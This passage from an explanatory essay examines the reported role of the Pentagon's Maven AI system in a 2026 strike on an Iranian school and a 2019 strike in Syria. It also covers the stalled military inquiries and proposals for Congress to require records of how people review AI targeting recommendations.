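The role of AI is less certain. Maven, a Pentagon programme, uses AI to identify possible targets from images and other data. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Bloomberg cited officials involved in an internal review that the Pentagon has not released, so outsiders can't check their account against the records.

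Erfan (2026) gives a fuller summary of Bloomberg's report in a partisan newsletter, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. The headline is misleading because, according to the summary, investigators named reliance on AI as only one contributing cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images and staff cuts.

Even if Maven recommended the site, that would not prove that AI caused the strike. Analysts working without AI could have made the same mistake if the military's data still listed the school as part of the naval site. But Maven may have made the error less likely to be noticed, by presenting an old entry so quickly and convincingly that analysts did not check it.

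To distinguish these explanations, investigators would need to know when someone last updated the entry for the building, what Maven displayed and which images it used. They would also need to know who approved the target, how long that person spent on it and whether they saw a recent image. Independent analysts could then repeat the review with the information available on 27 February, preferably with the school mixed in among other targets so that they did not recognise it.

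David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October 2026 that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. This is his opinion, not a finding of the inquiry. If he is right, somebody approved the strike, but they may not have checked whether the building was still a military target.

Neither of the proposals for autonomous weapons would have helped much here. A glass-box recording might confirm that a person ordered the launch, but it would probably not include the earlier choice of target. Investigators can identify a Tomahawk from its wreckage, but they can't tell from the wreckage whether an analyst or a computer first proposed the coordinates.

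### The Defense Department's response

When The Yeshiva World published *TARGETING OVERHAUL* in September 2026, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility for the strike. By then, US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, had tightened its targeting procedures and begun to use more AI to verify intelligence. An additional automated check might detect that an image is ten years old, but it might also lead a tired analyst to trust a target more because two systems had approved it. The second check therefore needs its own log entry and its own tests with deliberately planted errors.

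The military opened an investigation in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed a related intelligence review. EconoTimes reported in late October that the inquiry was still unpublished and that AI's role was unresolved. The Pentagon may have legitimate reasons to withhold some intelligence, but until it releases more, the public can't tell whether it lacks records of the human review or is keeping them secret.

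Outsiders have waited much longer for records of an earlier attack. In October 2019, as US special forces raided the compound of Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria, an American air attack hit a vehicle about 300 metres away. It killed two farm workers and severely injured a third, Barakat. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that Maven detected the vehicle after human observers missed it, and that the ground commander then called in the attack.

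The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results. In this account, a person clearly made the decision to attack, but outsiders don't know what the commander saw or did to identify the people in the vehicle.

Shabibi argues that no evidence shows that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. The title makes a stronger claim, but a rise in deaths after AI was introduced would not prove that AI caused it, because the number and type of attacks may also have changed. A fair comparison would need records of which strikes used Maven and how people checked its output, and the military has not published enough of these.

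### What Congress could ask for

In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Oliverio (2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposed questions for lawmakers to ask defence officials about the use of AI in targeting and protections against civilian harm.

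In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee had already approved new rules in its draft of the annual defence policy bill. According to the Arms Control Association, the rules would require systems that people can supervise and stop, and that record the data and logic used to select targets. The military would also have to set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The committee supported wider use of these technologies, so it did not intend the records as a step towards a ban.

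Records of data and logic could help investigators find out why software recommended a school as a target. But they might not show who reviewed the recommendation, what that person saw or how long they took. Congress could require the military to record those facts when the reviewer decides, and to keep them with the system's output.

The repository could also miss the kind of error that Bloomberg's sources describe. If Maven correctly processed an outdated entry and an analyst approved it, the military might not classify the event as a system failure or unintended behaviour. A rule requiring a report whenever an AI-recommended strike hit a civilian building would avoid this problem, if someone outside the unit could also report the strike.
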